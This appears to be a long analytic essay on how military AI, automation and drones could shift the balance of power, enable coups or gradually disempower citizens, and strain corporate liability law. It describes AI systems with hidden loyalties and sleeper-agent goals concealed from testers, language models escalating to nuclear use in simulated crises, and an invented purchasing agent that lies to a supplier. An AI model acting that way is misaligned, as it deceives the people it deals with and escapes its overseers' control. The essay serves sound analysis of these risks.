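A country with few young people can't easily raise a large army, even if it is rich. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz expects military AI to appeal especially to countries with plenty of capital but small populations or expensive labour, such as Australia, Canada, Israel and much of Europe. Suppose a rich country has 200,000 soldiers and its poorer neighbour has 800,000. If the rich country can give each soldier five machines that each fight as well as a person, and the neighbour can't afford any, the rich country has the larger force.

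Ukraine's army has tried using machines in place of soldiers on a small scale. Severini (2026), in *War by Other Means*, describes an attack near Lyptsi in December 2024, in which dozens of remotely controlled flying and wheeled machines overran Russian positions, cleared mines and set up a defensive perimeter. Severini argues that even robots that fight worse than people are a good investment for Ukraine, whose enemy has more than three times its population. Russia can mobilise more men but has trouble getting advanced electronics, so it may reasonably choose to keep sending infantry.

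Ageing is also a problem for large countries. Andreas Urbanski writes in RUSI's *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence* that China will have 250 million fewer people by 2050 and lose at least a quarter of its workforce. Machines could make up for much of the military strength China would otherwise lose. Automation therefore weakens the link between population and power, but it doesn't clearly favour small states, because the most populous countries can build robots too.

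### Lanchester's square law

Since the Second World War, rich countries have mostly bought small numbers of expensive weapons. Horowitz suggests that AI could "bring quantity back into the equation", because many cheap machines that coordinate well might overwhelm a few excellent ones.

The usual argument for numbers comes from the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, who published it during the First World War. Let two forces have *A* and *B* units, and let each unit destroy enemy units at a rate of *a* or *b*. Then

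d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*.

*aA*² and *bB*² therefore fall at the same rate, 2*abAB*, so the difference between them never changes. The side that starts with the larger value still has units left when the other has none. This means a force's strength is its units' effectiveness multiplied by the square of their number.

Under Lanchester's square law, if 2,000 drones fight 1,000 equally good ones, the larger force wins with √(2,000² − 1,000²), or about 1,732, left, so it loses only about 268. To win, the smaller force would need drones more than four times as effective. On a fixed budget, a drone that is twice as effective is worth buying only if it costs less than about 1.4 times as much, because a higher price means fewer drones.

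Lanchester's square law applies when every unit can fire at any enemy and survivors immediately pick new targets. If units instead fight one-on-one or fire blindly into an area, strength is just effectiveness times number, and a force half the size needs to be only twice as good. Real battles fit neither version well. Lucas and Turkes, in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (2004), tested several such laws on daily losses from these two Second World War battles, and none fitted particularly well.

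The square law is an even worse guide to the drones that matter most in Ukraine. An FPV drone explodes on its first attack, so it can't attack again. It is more like a shell than a tank, and doubling the number of shells roughly doubles the damage.

Larger numbers can still have a disproportionate effect when they overwhelm a defence. If an air defence battery can stop 40 drones in one raid, an attacker who sends 50 gets 10 through, while one who sends 100 gets 60 through, six times as many for twice the price. The defender may also run out of missiles. According to Urbanski, in the Iran war, drones worth a few thousand dollars forced the United States and its partners to fire interceptors worth millions. The United States used about half its Patriot missiles, which will take four to five years to replace. Ukraine has responded to such attacks by building cheap interceptor drones, so the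 attacker's price advantage may not last.

### Factories as military power

Drones are made largely from commercial parts such as motors, batteries and cameras, so a country with large civilian factories can make many of them. Popa (2026), in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*, reports that factories worldwide installed 603,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of them in China. The American figure is from InfoCom's *Στα 5 εκατ. τα βιομηχανικά ρομπότ που λειτουργούσαν παγκοσμίως το 2025* (2026), and the other figures in the table are from RUSI.

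| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots installed in 2025 | 354,000 | 38,500 |
| Humanoid robots sold by the country's makers in 2025 | More than 10,000 | Fewer than 500 |
| Electricity generating capacity added in 2024 | 429 GW | 51 GW |

China has about four times as many people as the United States, so it installs only a little over twice as many robots per person, but the totals would matter more in a war between them. American allies narrow the gap somewhat. By InfoCom's figures, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany together installed about 130,000 robots, a little over a third of China's number.

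Automated factories would also ease the competition between armies and industry for workers in a long war. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a car plant in Chongqing where more than 2,000 robots and autonomous vehicles build a car every minute. In theory, the plant can run without human labour. A country with many such plants could conscript their former workers and lose little production.

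Robot installations are only an indirect measure of military output. Ukraine has few industrial robots, but it built about 4 million drones and robotic systems in 2025 by Urbanski's count. Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, puts Ukraine's drone output at nearly 5 million. The Pentagon ordered 22,320 systems under its drone initiative and had received fewer than 3,000 by mid-2026. At its 2025 rate, Ukraine could build that many systems as the Pentagon ordered in about two days, although some of the American models may be harder to make.

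There is no good public figure for how many military drones China could build. Urbanski mentions an estimate that China's civilian factories could build nearly a billion a year, but doesn't give a source. The estimate deserves some suspicion because it is more than 100 times the number Ukraine planned to build in 2026.

Trade gives China and the United States ways to hurt each other. China makes 90–98% of the permanent magnets in drone motors and has tightened its export controls on rare earths since 2025. But its humanoid robot industry relies on American chips and software from Nvidia, according to MERICS's *Embodied AI*. Cheung's *The PRC's Robotics Industry* adds that China imports torque sensors and the precision gears used in robot joints. China is trying to replace these imports, and its rivals are looking for other sources of magnets.

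A large stockpile of weapons can also become obsolete. Ukrainian firms now redesign drones within weeks, while car plants go several years between new models. If an enemy found a way to jam one type of drone, a country that had built ten million of them in advance might have wasted most of the money it spent on them.

### Could one economy outgrow the rest?

Even small differences in growth rates make economies very unequal in size over time, and automation could make those differences large. If two economies start out equal and one grows by 30% a year while the other grows by 3%, the first will be about ten times as large after ten years. It could then spend about ten times as much on defence as its rival while using the same share of its income. No large economy has ever grown by 30% a year for a decade, but if robots could build copies of themselves and their factories in a year, the robot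 part of the economy could double every year.

Tom Davidson takes the argument further in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He suggests that growth might itself speed up as an economy got larger, because it could turn its output into more AI workers, who would produce more output. In his simplest model, output at time *t* is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

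where *Y*₀ is output at the start and *k* is a constant. The growth rate is *kY*, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose the larger of two countries has twice the output of the smaller and starts by growing at 4% a year, while the smaller grows at 2%. After 20 years it is six times as large, and after 24 years it is 26 times as large. In year 25 the formula makes its output infinite, so the model can only describe a limited period.

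Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, call this process an "industrial explosion". In their account, AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots without them, and eventually machines build things atom by atom. They discuss whether the physical economy could come to double every week, and whether authoritarian states could lose the race to advanced AI but win the industrial one. The second question is a practical one because China leads in factory robots.

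Davidson's first objection to his own argument concerns trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading, the rest of the world could form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world alone. Davidson thinks this is possible, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

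A country that stopped trading would also lose goods it can't make, such as the chip-making machines of the Dutch company ASML. Davidson thinks a leading country might accept a large temporary loss if its economy would soon double every year. Members of a winning bloc might worry that a majority of them would later cut off trade with the rest, but a shared ideology could hold the bloc together.

Davidson finds technological diffusion, the spread of inventions by copying, much harder to dismiss. Japan and China grew very quickly in the last century by adopting technology developed elsewhere. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. If an American AI taught a German manufacturer to build advanced robots, those robots would be in Germany. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow everyone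 else only if its government made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He holds these views tentatively, and notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much.

In a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a forecaster who worked on the scenario *AI 2027* objects that people copy technology at human speed. If AI made the leader's progress 100 times faster, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress, and anything a rival copied would already be obsolete. Davidson replies that AI would help the followers copy faster too. The two agree on much once they specify how far behind the followers' AI is. Urbanski, citing Stanford's AI Index, thinks Chinese models have essentially caught up with American ones. A gap of some months wouldn't matter much at industry's present speed, but it could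 be decisive at 100 times that speed.

### Having machines and using them well

Whether more or better machines give a state more power depends on how its armed forces use them. Horowitz's "adoption capacity" theory predicts that a military innovation spreads slowly if it is expensive or requires an organisation to change a lot. Britain built the first aircraft carrier in 1918, but its admirals had made their careers on battleships and saw carriers mainly as a source of spotter planes. The American and Japanese navies used them as floating airfields, which was far more effective. Horowitz thinks the leading military power runs the greatest risk of repeating Britain's mistake. His example is the US Navy, which passed over an armed stealth drone and spent the money on a drone that refuels crewed aircraft.

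He also describes two ways military AI could spread. If it is similar to commercial AI, many countries can copy it quickly, early leads don't last, and armies compete on numbers and tactics. If the important systems, such as software that runs a whole battle, have no civilian counterpart, the United States, China and perhaps Russia could get well ahead of everyone else. Drones so far fit the first pattern, since both sides in Ukraine use commercial parts, but software for directing thousands of them at once may fit the second.

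In *Military Power* (2004), Stephen Biddle makes the related argument that the outcomes of land battles since 1918 have depended mainly on "force employment", meaning how armies use what they have. Troops who disperse, hide and combine different weapons can survive enormous firepower, while those who don't can lose badly even with good equipment. In *Back in the Trenches* (2023), he applied this to Ukraine, where some offensives had succeeded and others had failed with much the same weapons. Drones have become far more important since then. Russian infantry now advance in tiny groups, which is the sort of adaptation he would expect, but it also shows how much harder it has become to concentrate an attacking force.

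Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), treat AI as a tool for making predictions, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a tank. They argue that as AI makes prediction easier, good data and human judgement about what is worth doing become more valuable, because they make predictions useful and AI can't easily provide them. An army that can find every enemy vehicle still has to decide whether destroying them would win the war or widen it, so good officers may matter more.

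Lindsay extends this in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2024). He argues that companies train AI on plentiful data from stable markets, but war is rare and chaotic, and enemies change their behaviour on purpose. He revisits the argument of David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on President Reagan's missile defence programme. Parnas pointed out that programmers usually made military software reliable by fixing it in the field, which would be impossible in a war that lasted 30 to 90 minutes.

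AI agents now do much more than predict, which weakens Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument as it applies to routine staff work. The argument is still persuasive when applied to political aims, because a government can't determine from more data which aims are worth dying for.

The war in Ukraine partly supports both sides of this debate. Drones have helped a smaller country hold off a much larger one for years, as those who expect machines to replace manpower would predict. But Russia copied or countered most Ukrainian innovations, and neither side gained a lasting advantage, which fits Horowitz's account of rapid diffusion. Ukraine also had foreign money and equipment, so nobody can say how it would have done with drones alone. Contrary to what Lindsay's argument would suggest, the long war on a fairly static front has produced an enormous amount of data. His argument would apply better to the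 first days of a war over Taiwan, when neither side would have any comparable experience.

### Escalation at machine speed

Automated forces could start or widen a war before anyone had decided to. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, consider two ways AI might affect a decision to fight. A machine could act by itself, for example if two countries' underwater drones reacted to each other or a program answered a cyberattack automatically. AI could also advise leaders, who might trust it too much because it talks like a person.

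*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes an extreme version of the first problem. Governments program "red lines" into huge drone fleets to look tough in negotiations. When one fleet crosses a line, the other side's fleet counterattacks, which crosses a further line, and so on. Leaders find this difficult to reverse, and trying makes them look weak to their own citizens. This is a hypothetical scenario, not evidence that it will happen. Its most doubtful assumption is that governments would set up automatic counterattacks larger than the offence and keep them after the first accidents.

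Rivera and colleagues tested the second problem in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) by having language models lead eight fictional countries. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

Newer models have not behaved more peacefully. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. According to Vision of Humanity, models used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the crises and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76%. Payne found that threats provoked a stronger response more often than compliance. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose to give in or withdraw.

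Such results don't show that the same models would recommend nuclear war to a real president. The models may have treated the crisis as a game or a piece of fiction, where escalation is normal, and newer ones might behave differently. The simulations also lacked human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparth and colleagues, compares language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts on strategy but differed significantly in particular actions. A tired leader whose AI adviser never suggests backing down is a more realistic danger than an AI with launch codes.

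### Striking before a rival pulls ahead

A state that expects a rival to become unbeatable has a reason to attack while it still can. Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this point in *The Manhattan Trap* to criticise proposals for an American race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly every mental task. If the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, as supporters of the race think, and China and Russia know this, they would have good reason to sabotage or bomb American data centres before the project succeeded.

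For the advantage to be decisive, the AI would have to improve too suddenly for rivals to keep up and also stop them from retaliating with nuclear weapons. Preventing retaliation would be difficult, and a country that can still destroy its enemy's cities is very hard to conquer, even for an opponent with ten times as many drones. The threat of retaliation also limits what a country could achieve through faster growth, unless it found a way to locate submarines and mobile missiles or to shoot down nearly every warhead.

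Katzke and Futerman describe the race between states as a trust dilemma. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, each state would hold back if it were sure the other would too, and races only because it fears the other won't. They think holding back is better because even the winner would risk war, loss of control over its AI, and a dangerous concentration of power at home. If so, reliable inspections could end the race. The argument is less convincing for a leader who thinks those risks are small, or who would welcome the concentration of power.

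In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage. If one country tried, its rivals would spy on the project, corrupt its training runs, launch cyberattacks on its data centres and, as a last resort, bomb them. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and suggests building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

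Critics who doubt the analogy include Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the research organisation RAND, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), and Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a rival may not know how close an AI project is to success. Horowitz noted in 2018 that AI progress is much harder to observe than the construction of an aircraft carrier, so governments are likely to assume the worst. Sabotage may also fail or only cause a delay. If the cost of training a given model halves every eight months, as in the estimate that Goldstein and Salib cite, a country that lost half its data centres could in principle train the same model eight months later.

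Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right that governments will consider sabotaging rival AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it. But deterrence requires both sides to agree on what would trigger an attack. Ordinary commercial AI development now looks much like the first stage of a bid for dominance, so a threat to attack such a bid could fail to deter anyone, or could start a war over an ordinary commercial product.

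### What small states and armed groups gain

Automation mainly gives small states a better chance of resisting invasion. They can buy cheap drones without supporting a large army or air force, and Horowitz notes that some of them, such as Singapore, are strong in AI research. Drones may not let them threaten large states, however, because conquering and governing a country still requires someone to occupy towns and deal with the people in them.

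Many of these states would depend on foreign companies. Severini mentions that Elon Musk refused to let Ukraine use his Starlink satellite network in the waters around Crimea. Even the United States had to haggle with Musk's company SpaceX during the Iran war over which subscription it needed to control its drones, and the cost of each drone doubled. A small state would have much less bargaining power.

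Armed groups can now attack targets that only states could once reach. From late 2023, the Houthis in Yemen used drones and missiles to drive much commercial shipping away from the Red Sea, despite having no real navy. Better software could make such attacks easier. Urbanski warns that the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and modify them, and nobody can switch off a copy remotely. The hardware is easier to control. A drone campaign uses up motors, batteries and explosives every day, so most groups need a state to supply them, as Iran has supplied the Houthis.

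## Would rulers with automated forces still need their people?

Rulers with automated forces would need far fewer people to fight wars and keep order. They would still need workers, taxpayers and officials, unless machines had replaced those too. An automated military would therefore weaken, but not remove, citizens' hold over their government. How much that matters depends on why citizens have rights, and many scholars think armies were a large part of the reason.

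### Votes for soldiers

Many countries extended the vote during or soon after a major war. Canada's Military Voters Act of 1917 gave the vote to everyone serving in the armed forces, including nurses, and Britain abolished the property requirements for male voters in 1918. The usual explanation is that governments needed millions of people to fight and had to offer them something in return.

*War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) turns this explanation into a formal model. In the model, a small elite rules a country and conscripts everyone else. Fighting hard is dangerous, and officers can't watch every soldier, so soldiers need a reason to make the effort. The elite could promise them money after the war, but could stop paying once peace looks secure. Giving soldiers the vote is more credible, because they can then set taxes and benefits themselves.

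In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, democracy is most likely when the foreign threat is moderate. If the threat is small, the elite would rather risk defeat than share its wealth. If the threat is very large, the elite will keep needing soldiers, so they can believe its promise of money and it can keep power. They think this is why Prussia, and later Germany, built a welfare state without becoming a democracy. Their theory covers only mass armies, and a ruler with a robot army would have no reason to make such promises to soldiers.

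The history only partly fits the model. Ticchi and Vindigni's list of countries that adopted universal suffrage around the First World War includes Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, which were all neutral. These countries may have extended the vote because they feared invasion, or for reasons unrelated to war.

In *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (2018), Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues tested the idea on almost two centuries of data. Among countries where some men still could not vote, they found 47 extensions of the male vote. Without conscription, the chance of an extension was about 1.5% a year, in war or peace. With conscription, it was 2.3% in peacetime and 11.9% in wartime. At those rates, a country that fought a four-year war with conscripts would have had about a 40% chance of extending the vote, compared with 6% for one that fought without them.

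Conscription had no such effect on votes for women, whom states rarely conscripted. This makes it less likely that conscription was just more common in countries that were becoming more democratic anyway. But Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and other democratic reforms or the survival of democracies. There is therefore much better evidence that military service helped men win the vote than that it helped anyone keep it.

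Soldiers also gained pensions. The first large public pension system in the United States was for Civil War veterans and their families. Alesina, Reich and Riboni argue that European rulers began to provide public goods and promote a national identity when they replaced mercenaries with conscripts (*Nation-building, nationalism, and wars*, Marginal Revolution, 2017).

### The end of the mass army

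Armies of millions existed for only about a century. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) studied 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000 and found that railways were the main reason for such large armies. Earlier armies mostly lived off the land, so a very large one would have starved if it stayed in one place. From about 1859, trains could supply millions of men, and some states fielded a tenth of their population. Armies shrank after about 1970, when guided missiles let states hit distant targets precisely. The evidence on missiles is weaker, because states may have bought them after already deciding to have smaller armies.

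These findings help answer an objection to the theory. A commenter on the forum post *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* points out that infantry with pikes and guns had convincingly challenged mounted knights by about 1500, centuries before most countries became democracies. But the infantry armies of 1500 were small enough for a king to hire, and he did not need the cooperation of most of the population until armies became much larger.

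Democracy has survived the decline of mass armies, which counts against the view that it depends on them. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and both remained democracies. The number of democracies worldwide more than doubled over the rest of the century. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has been one of Latin America's most stable democracies ever since.

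John Ferejohn and Frances Rosenbluth are less reassuring in their book *Forged Through Fire*. According to NYU Law, they argue that professional armies and robotics make ordinary people less important, which removes some of the pressure to widen democracy. Existing democracies could survive this even if new ones became rarer. Professional armies also still consist of people who can refuse orders, and every democracy so far has needed a large human workforce, so there is no precedent for a country that has neither.

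### When soldiers refuse

A coup depends on soldiers even if most of them take no part in it. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains this with a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers mainly want to avoid fighting one another, so they side with whoever they expect to win. A plotter who controls a tenth of the army can succeed if the rest believe that everyone else has already accepted the new government. In established democracies this works against plotters, because soldiers expect their comrades to uphold the constitution.

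Conscripting ordinary citizens does not reliably prevent coups. Argentina had conscription for most of the twentieth century and still had several coups, and conscripts helped to overthrow Chile's elected government in 1973. In 1961, however, French generals in Algeria rebelled against President de Gaulle and failed because conscripts refused to obey them. Ingesson and colleagues regard the French case as an exception. They found no sign that conscription makes coups less likely, and suspect that officers' attitudes matter more.

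Similarly, the outcome of an uprising depends on whether enough soldiers refuse to suppress it. In Petrograd in 1917, troops who had fired on crowds mutinied the next day, and the tsar abdicated within a week. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters, but the government removed him and found other units that would go.

Machines would not share soldiers' worries about which side was winning or about shooting their neighbours. An automated military would refuse an order only if its makers had designed it to, so its behaviour in a crisis might depend on decisions engineers and officials made years earlier. Davidson thinks a plotter might need only about 10% of the machines to be loyal to him or her, if the others did nothing.

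### How a small group could use AI to take power

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills such as strategy, hacking and weapons design, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They describe three ways such AI could make a coup easier.

The first is singular loyalty, in which an AI workforce openly obeys one person or a small group. Suppose a country is close to war and its president insists, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow his orders. The engineers train them to obey both the law and the president, but nobody decides which comes first if the two conflict. Even if he never planned a coup, the president now has an army that might carry one out. Davidson thinks the US constitution was clearly meant to prevent this, but isn't sure that its text does.

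An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while serving someone else. Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI company is the person most likely to create one. Today, many employees would have to help or would notice. If AI did the research, the executive could order it to build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors and eventually to military systems. Researchers have already trained simple "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until a particular cue appears, but these are far cruder than a coup would require.

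Third, a few people might have exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Opponents could resist them with equally good AI, but perhaps not with much weaker AI. Exclusive access would also make the other two risks worse, since a company's outside auditors would struggle to find a loyalty hidden by a much better AI.

Forethought describes several ways a person or group could use these advantages to gain power. A leader could give orders to forces that already obeyed him, or forces with a hidden loyalty could turn against their commanders. A group with much better AI could hack into automated weapons or secretly build its own. AI could also help with older methods, such as gradually removing the checks on a president, which Davidson says turned Venezuela from a democracy into an autocracy.

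| Advantage | What AI would have to be able to do | Where it would have to be in use | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | Replace most soldiers or officials | Across the armed forces or government | People still steer most drones, but the United States is preparing a command for autonomous warfare |
| Secret loyalty | Do most AI research and hide its allegiance from expert testers | In an AI company first, then in the armed forces or government | OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the research tasks of a few hours that they receive |
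| Exclusive access | Far outperform human experts, and any AI that opponents have | Only within the group that controls it | Companies restrict some abilities, but several have models of similar quality |

AI research is the area where automation has come closest to what Forethought assumes. This matters most for secret loyalties, because when fewer people work on a model, fewer could notice tampering. But OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of those research tasks, so a company could not yet do without its researchers.

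Access has become more restricted in one respect. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two versions of one model. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. This is a sensible precaution against criminals, but it also lets a private company decide who may use some of the most powerful AI. Access is still far from exclusive, because many organisations can use Mythos and rival companies have comparable models.

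Military deployment is furthest from what Forethought assumes. Ukraine has more experience of drone warfare than almost any other country, yet a typical drone mission there still needs several people. But a coup wouldn't require a fully automated army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out, so a small automated force near the capital might be more dangerous than a large one at the border.

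Davidson gives a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States but calls the number "very made up". He suggests a couple of the necessary steps might each have a 40% chance, which would give 16% for one route, and then wonders whether to add the routes together. The 10% estimate is useful mainly as a sign of how seriously he takes the problem.

### Losing influence without a plot

Citizens could also lose their influence without anyone trying to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People deliberately steer them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also cannot function without people, which limits how badly they can treat them. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever existed without it.

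States depend on their citizens for more than taxes. They need police officers and soldiers, who come from the population and may refuse to harm it. They also need people to write, interpret and enforce the law, and those people use their own judgement. Even dictators have some of these needs. Kulveit and colleagues mention South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments' investment in education helped both countries become democracies about two generations later.

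AI could weaken all three kinds of dependence while making the government work better. Suppose a finance ministry lets AI draft the budget because its drafts contain fewer errors, and the tax office, courts and police then adopt AI for similar reasons. Ministers still sign the budget and citizens still vote, but after some years few ministers can explain what they are signing, and electing a new government has very little effect. The government also has less to lose by ignoring people, as in the intelligence curse.

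Kulveit and colleagues see a similar danger in culture. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so a belief that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep spreading such a belief. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critique of their paper, accepts this point.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to repair another would only move the problem from the first to the second. For example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on the government for money, whereas the government now depends on workers for much of its revenue. A government that paid each adult $30,000 a year could threaten to stop paying its critics, and they couldn't respond by going on strike.

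If people lose influence in one area, such as the economy, they could also lose it in others, such as politics and culture. A company that profits from replacing people can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Looser rules and friendlier public opinion then let it replace more people, which increases its profits again.

The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than today but have little say over the economy or the state. In "absolute disempowerment", they can no longer meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The first is much easier to believe, because the second requires people to lose their property or their government's protection as well as their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think absolute disempowerment could lead to extinction, but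 their case rests on historical analogies and reasoning about incentives, because nobody has measured how much influence people have over the economy or the state, or how fast that influence is changing.

### How the two accounts differ

Unlike a coup, gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone seeking or gaining power. It may leave even presidents and chief executives with little real control. For example, a president who approves whatever his AI advisers recommend might have no more influence than a voter.

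A coup could be over in days, although a president who weakens courts and parliaments first may take years. Gradual disempowerment would probably take longer, with no obvious moment to warn people. Each step might look like an improvement in public services.

Making AI obey its users would not by itself prevent a coup or a gradual takeover. A would-be dictator needs obedient AI, and every AI in a gradual takeover could be doing what its owner asked. To prevent coups, Forethought mainly recommends rules on what AI may do, checks for hidden loyalties, and shared control. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence, limiting AI's influence, and strengthening democratic control, but they say that nobody has a convincing plan.

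Sharing powerful AI among many companies would make a coup harder, but it could also increase the competition that leads companies to replace people. Automating armies and governments more slowly would help with both problems, but a country that did so would risk falling behind others.

### Would existing checks hold?

Rivalry between organisations is one reason to expect that rulers would still need their people. No big weapons manufacturer seems to have used its own products to overthrow its government, and Davidson attributes this partly to the number of suppliers and partly to the need for soldiers to operate the weapons. Automation could remove the need for soldiers, but several AI suppliers could still check one another's models for secret loyalties. Rival suppliers would offer less protection against a head of state with the legal authority to tell them all whom their machines should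 obey.

Plotters would also have to trust their machines. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, points out that an executive whose AI can hide its allegiance from everyone else should worry that it is hiding something from him too. Executives of AI companies already have comfortable lives, so even a one in 20 chance of handing power to a disloyal AI might deter them. Davidson replies that an executive could have much better tests than outsiders, and might already have accepted a similar risk when he put the AI on sale. An executive who wrongly believed the AI was loyal could still start a coup, though he might not stay in power for long.

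Davidson thinks technical difficulties could defeat a company's plot. A modern military would use hundreds of different AI systems, and its contractors and security staff would be looking for tampering. Today's AI agents would also be unreliable in a plot. Customers talked the one that ran Anthropic's office shop into giving discounts, and AI soldiers that were as easy to persuade would be of little use to a dictator.

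Laws and elections may also survive because people are used to them, as they did when mass armies disappeared. But part of this habit is what soldiers expect of one another, and that part would be lost if machines replaced them. Judges and voters would keep their habits, so a court could still rule that an order was illegal, but it would need someone to enforce the ruling.

AI could strengthen citizens as well as rulers. Journalists could search millions of documents for evidence of corruption, and an opposition party could afford legal advice that today only governments can pay for. These uses of AI would help most while power still depended on persuasion and the courts. They would help much less against an automated army, because the opposition's AI could suggest a response but couldn't command the government's robots.

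The economist Tyler Cowen thinks that checks and balances will probably last. In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), he argues that AI is likely to have many owners, and that Kulveit and colleagues give no good reason to expect AI systems in different countries to collude against people. But their argument does not require collusion, because companies and governments could each replace people for their own reasons. Wide ownership is a better objection, since people who owned much of the AI would still have economic power without jobs. They would keep that power only if the state continued to protect their property.

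Others reply that the state can regulate the economy, that culture can influence the state, and so on. Kulveit, in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, compares this to a shell game, because each reply is reasonable by itself but relies on another system that would also need people less. This is a fair criticism of anyone who discusses only one system at a time, but it does not show that all three would fail together. A state that acted early, while it still needed its citizens, might preserve their influence over the economy and culture.

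Even a ruler with a perfectly loyal robot army might need some cooperation from the public. In the discussion of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, one reader argues that no number of robots could secure a country's mines against a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel nearly everyone. Saboteurs would need to succeed only occasionally, and a modern economy produces little if its workers refuse to take part. Another reader replies that rulers will need less popular support as robots and raw materials replace workers as the source of wealth. The two largely agree about what robots could do, but disagree about whether a ruler who no longer needed the population would be willing to use mass violence against it.

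## Who is answerable when an AI-run company does harm?

The company usually has to answer, because it is a legal person that can owe damages and pay fines. This works fairly well if the victim only has to prove that the company caused the harm. It works badly if the law requires that someone knew of the wrong or intended it, because an AI-run company may have no such person. The victim may also get nothing if the company has no money, or if nobody can tell whose AI agent acted.

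### An invented case

Suppose an online shop sells electric bicycles. Its founder is its only shareholder, director and human worker, and AI agents do all the other work. She tells the purchasing agent to spend less on batteries. The agent falsely tells a supplier that another supplier has offered the same battery for $8 less. Nobody told it to lie. The supplier matches the price on 20,000 batteries, which costs it $160,000, and later learns that the offer never existed.

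The supplier's first claim is against the shop. The founder can't deny the deal, because most American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can conclude a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. She probably can't blame the software either. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a bereaved customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. Since January 2026, California has also barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

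The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, so the supplier would have to show that the shop had been careless too, perhaps because nobody checked a sample of the agent's messages. The case would be easier if the buyer had been a human employee, because an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit as part of their jobs, however careful the employer was. That rule requires an employee to have committed a wrong, which software cannot legally do.

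Fraud is harder still to prove, because it generally requires someone who knew that the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. Courts normally look for that person among the company's people. American courts attribute an employee's knowledge to the company, and have been able to convict companies of their employees' crimes since a Supreme Court ruling in 1909. English courts traditionally looked for a guilty mind among the people who direct the company, and Parliament extended this to senior managers in 2023. In the bicycle shop, only the founder's knowledge could count, and she didn't know about the false statement. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm and no person fairly meets the conditions for blame or liability.

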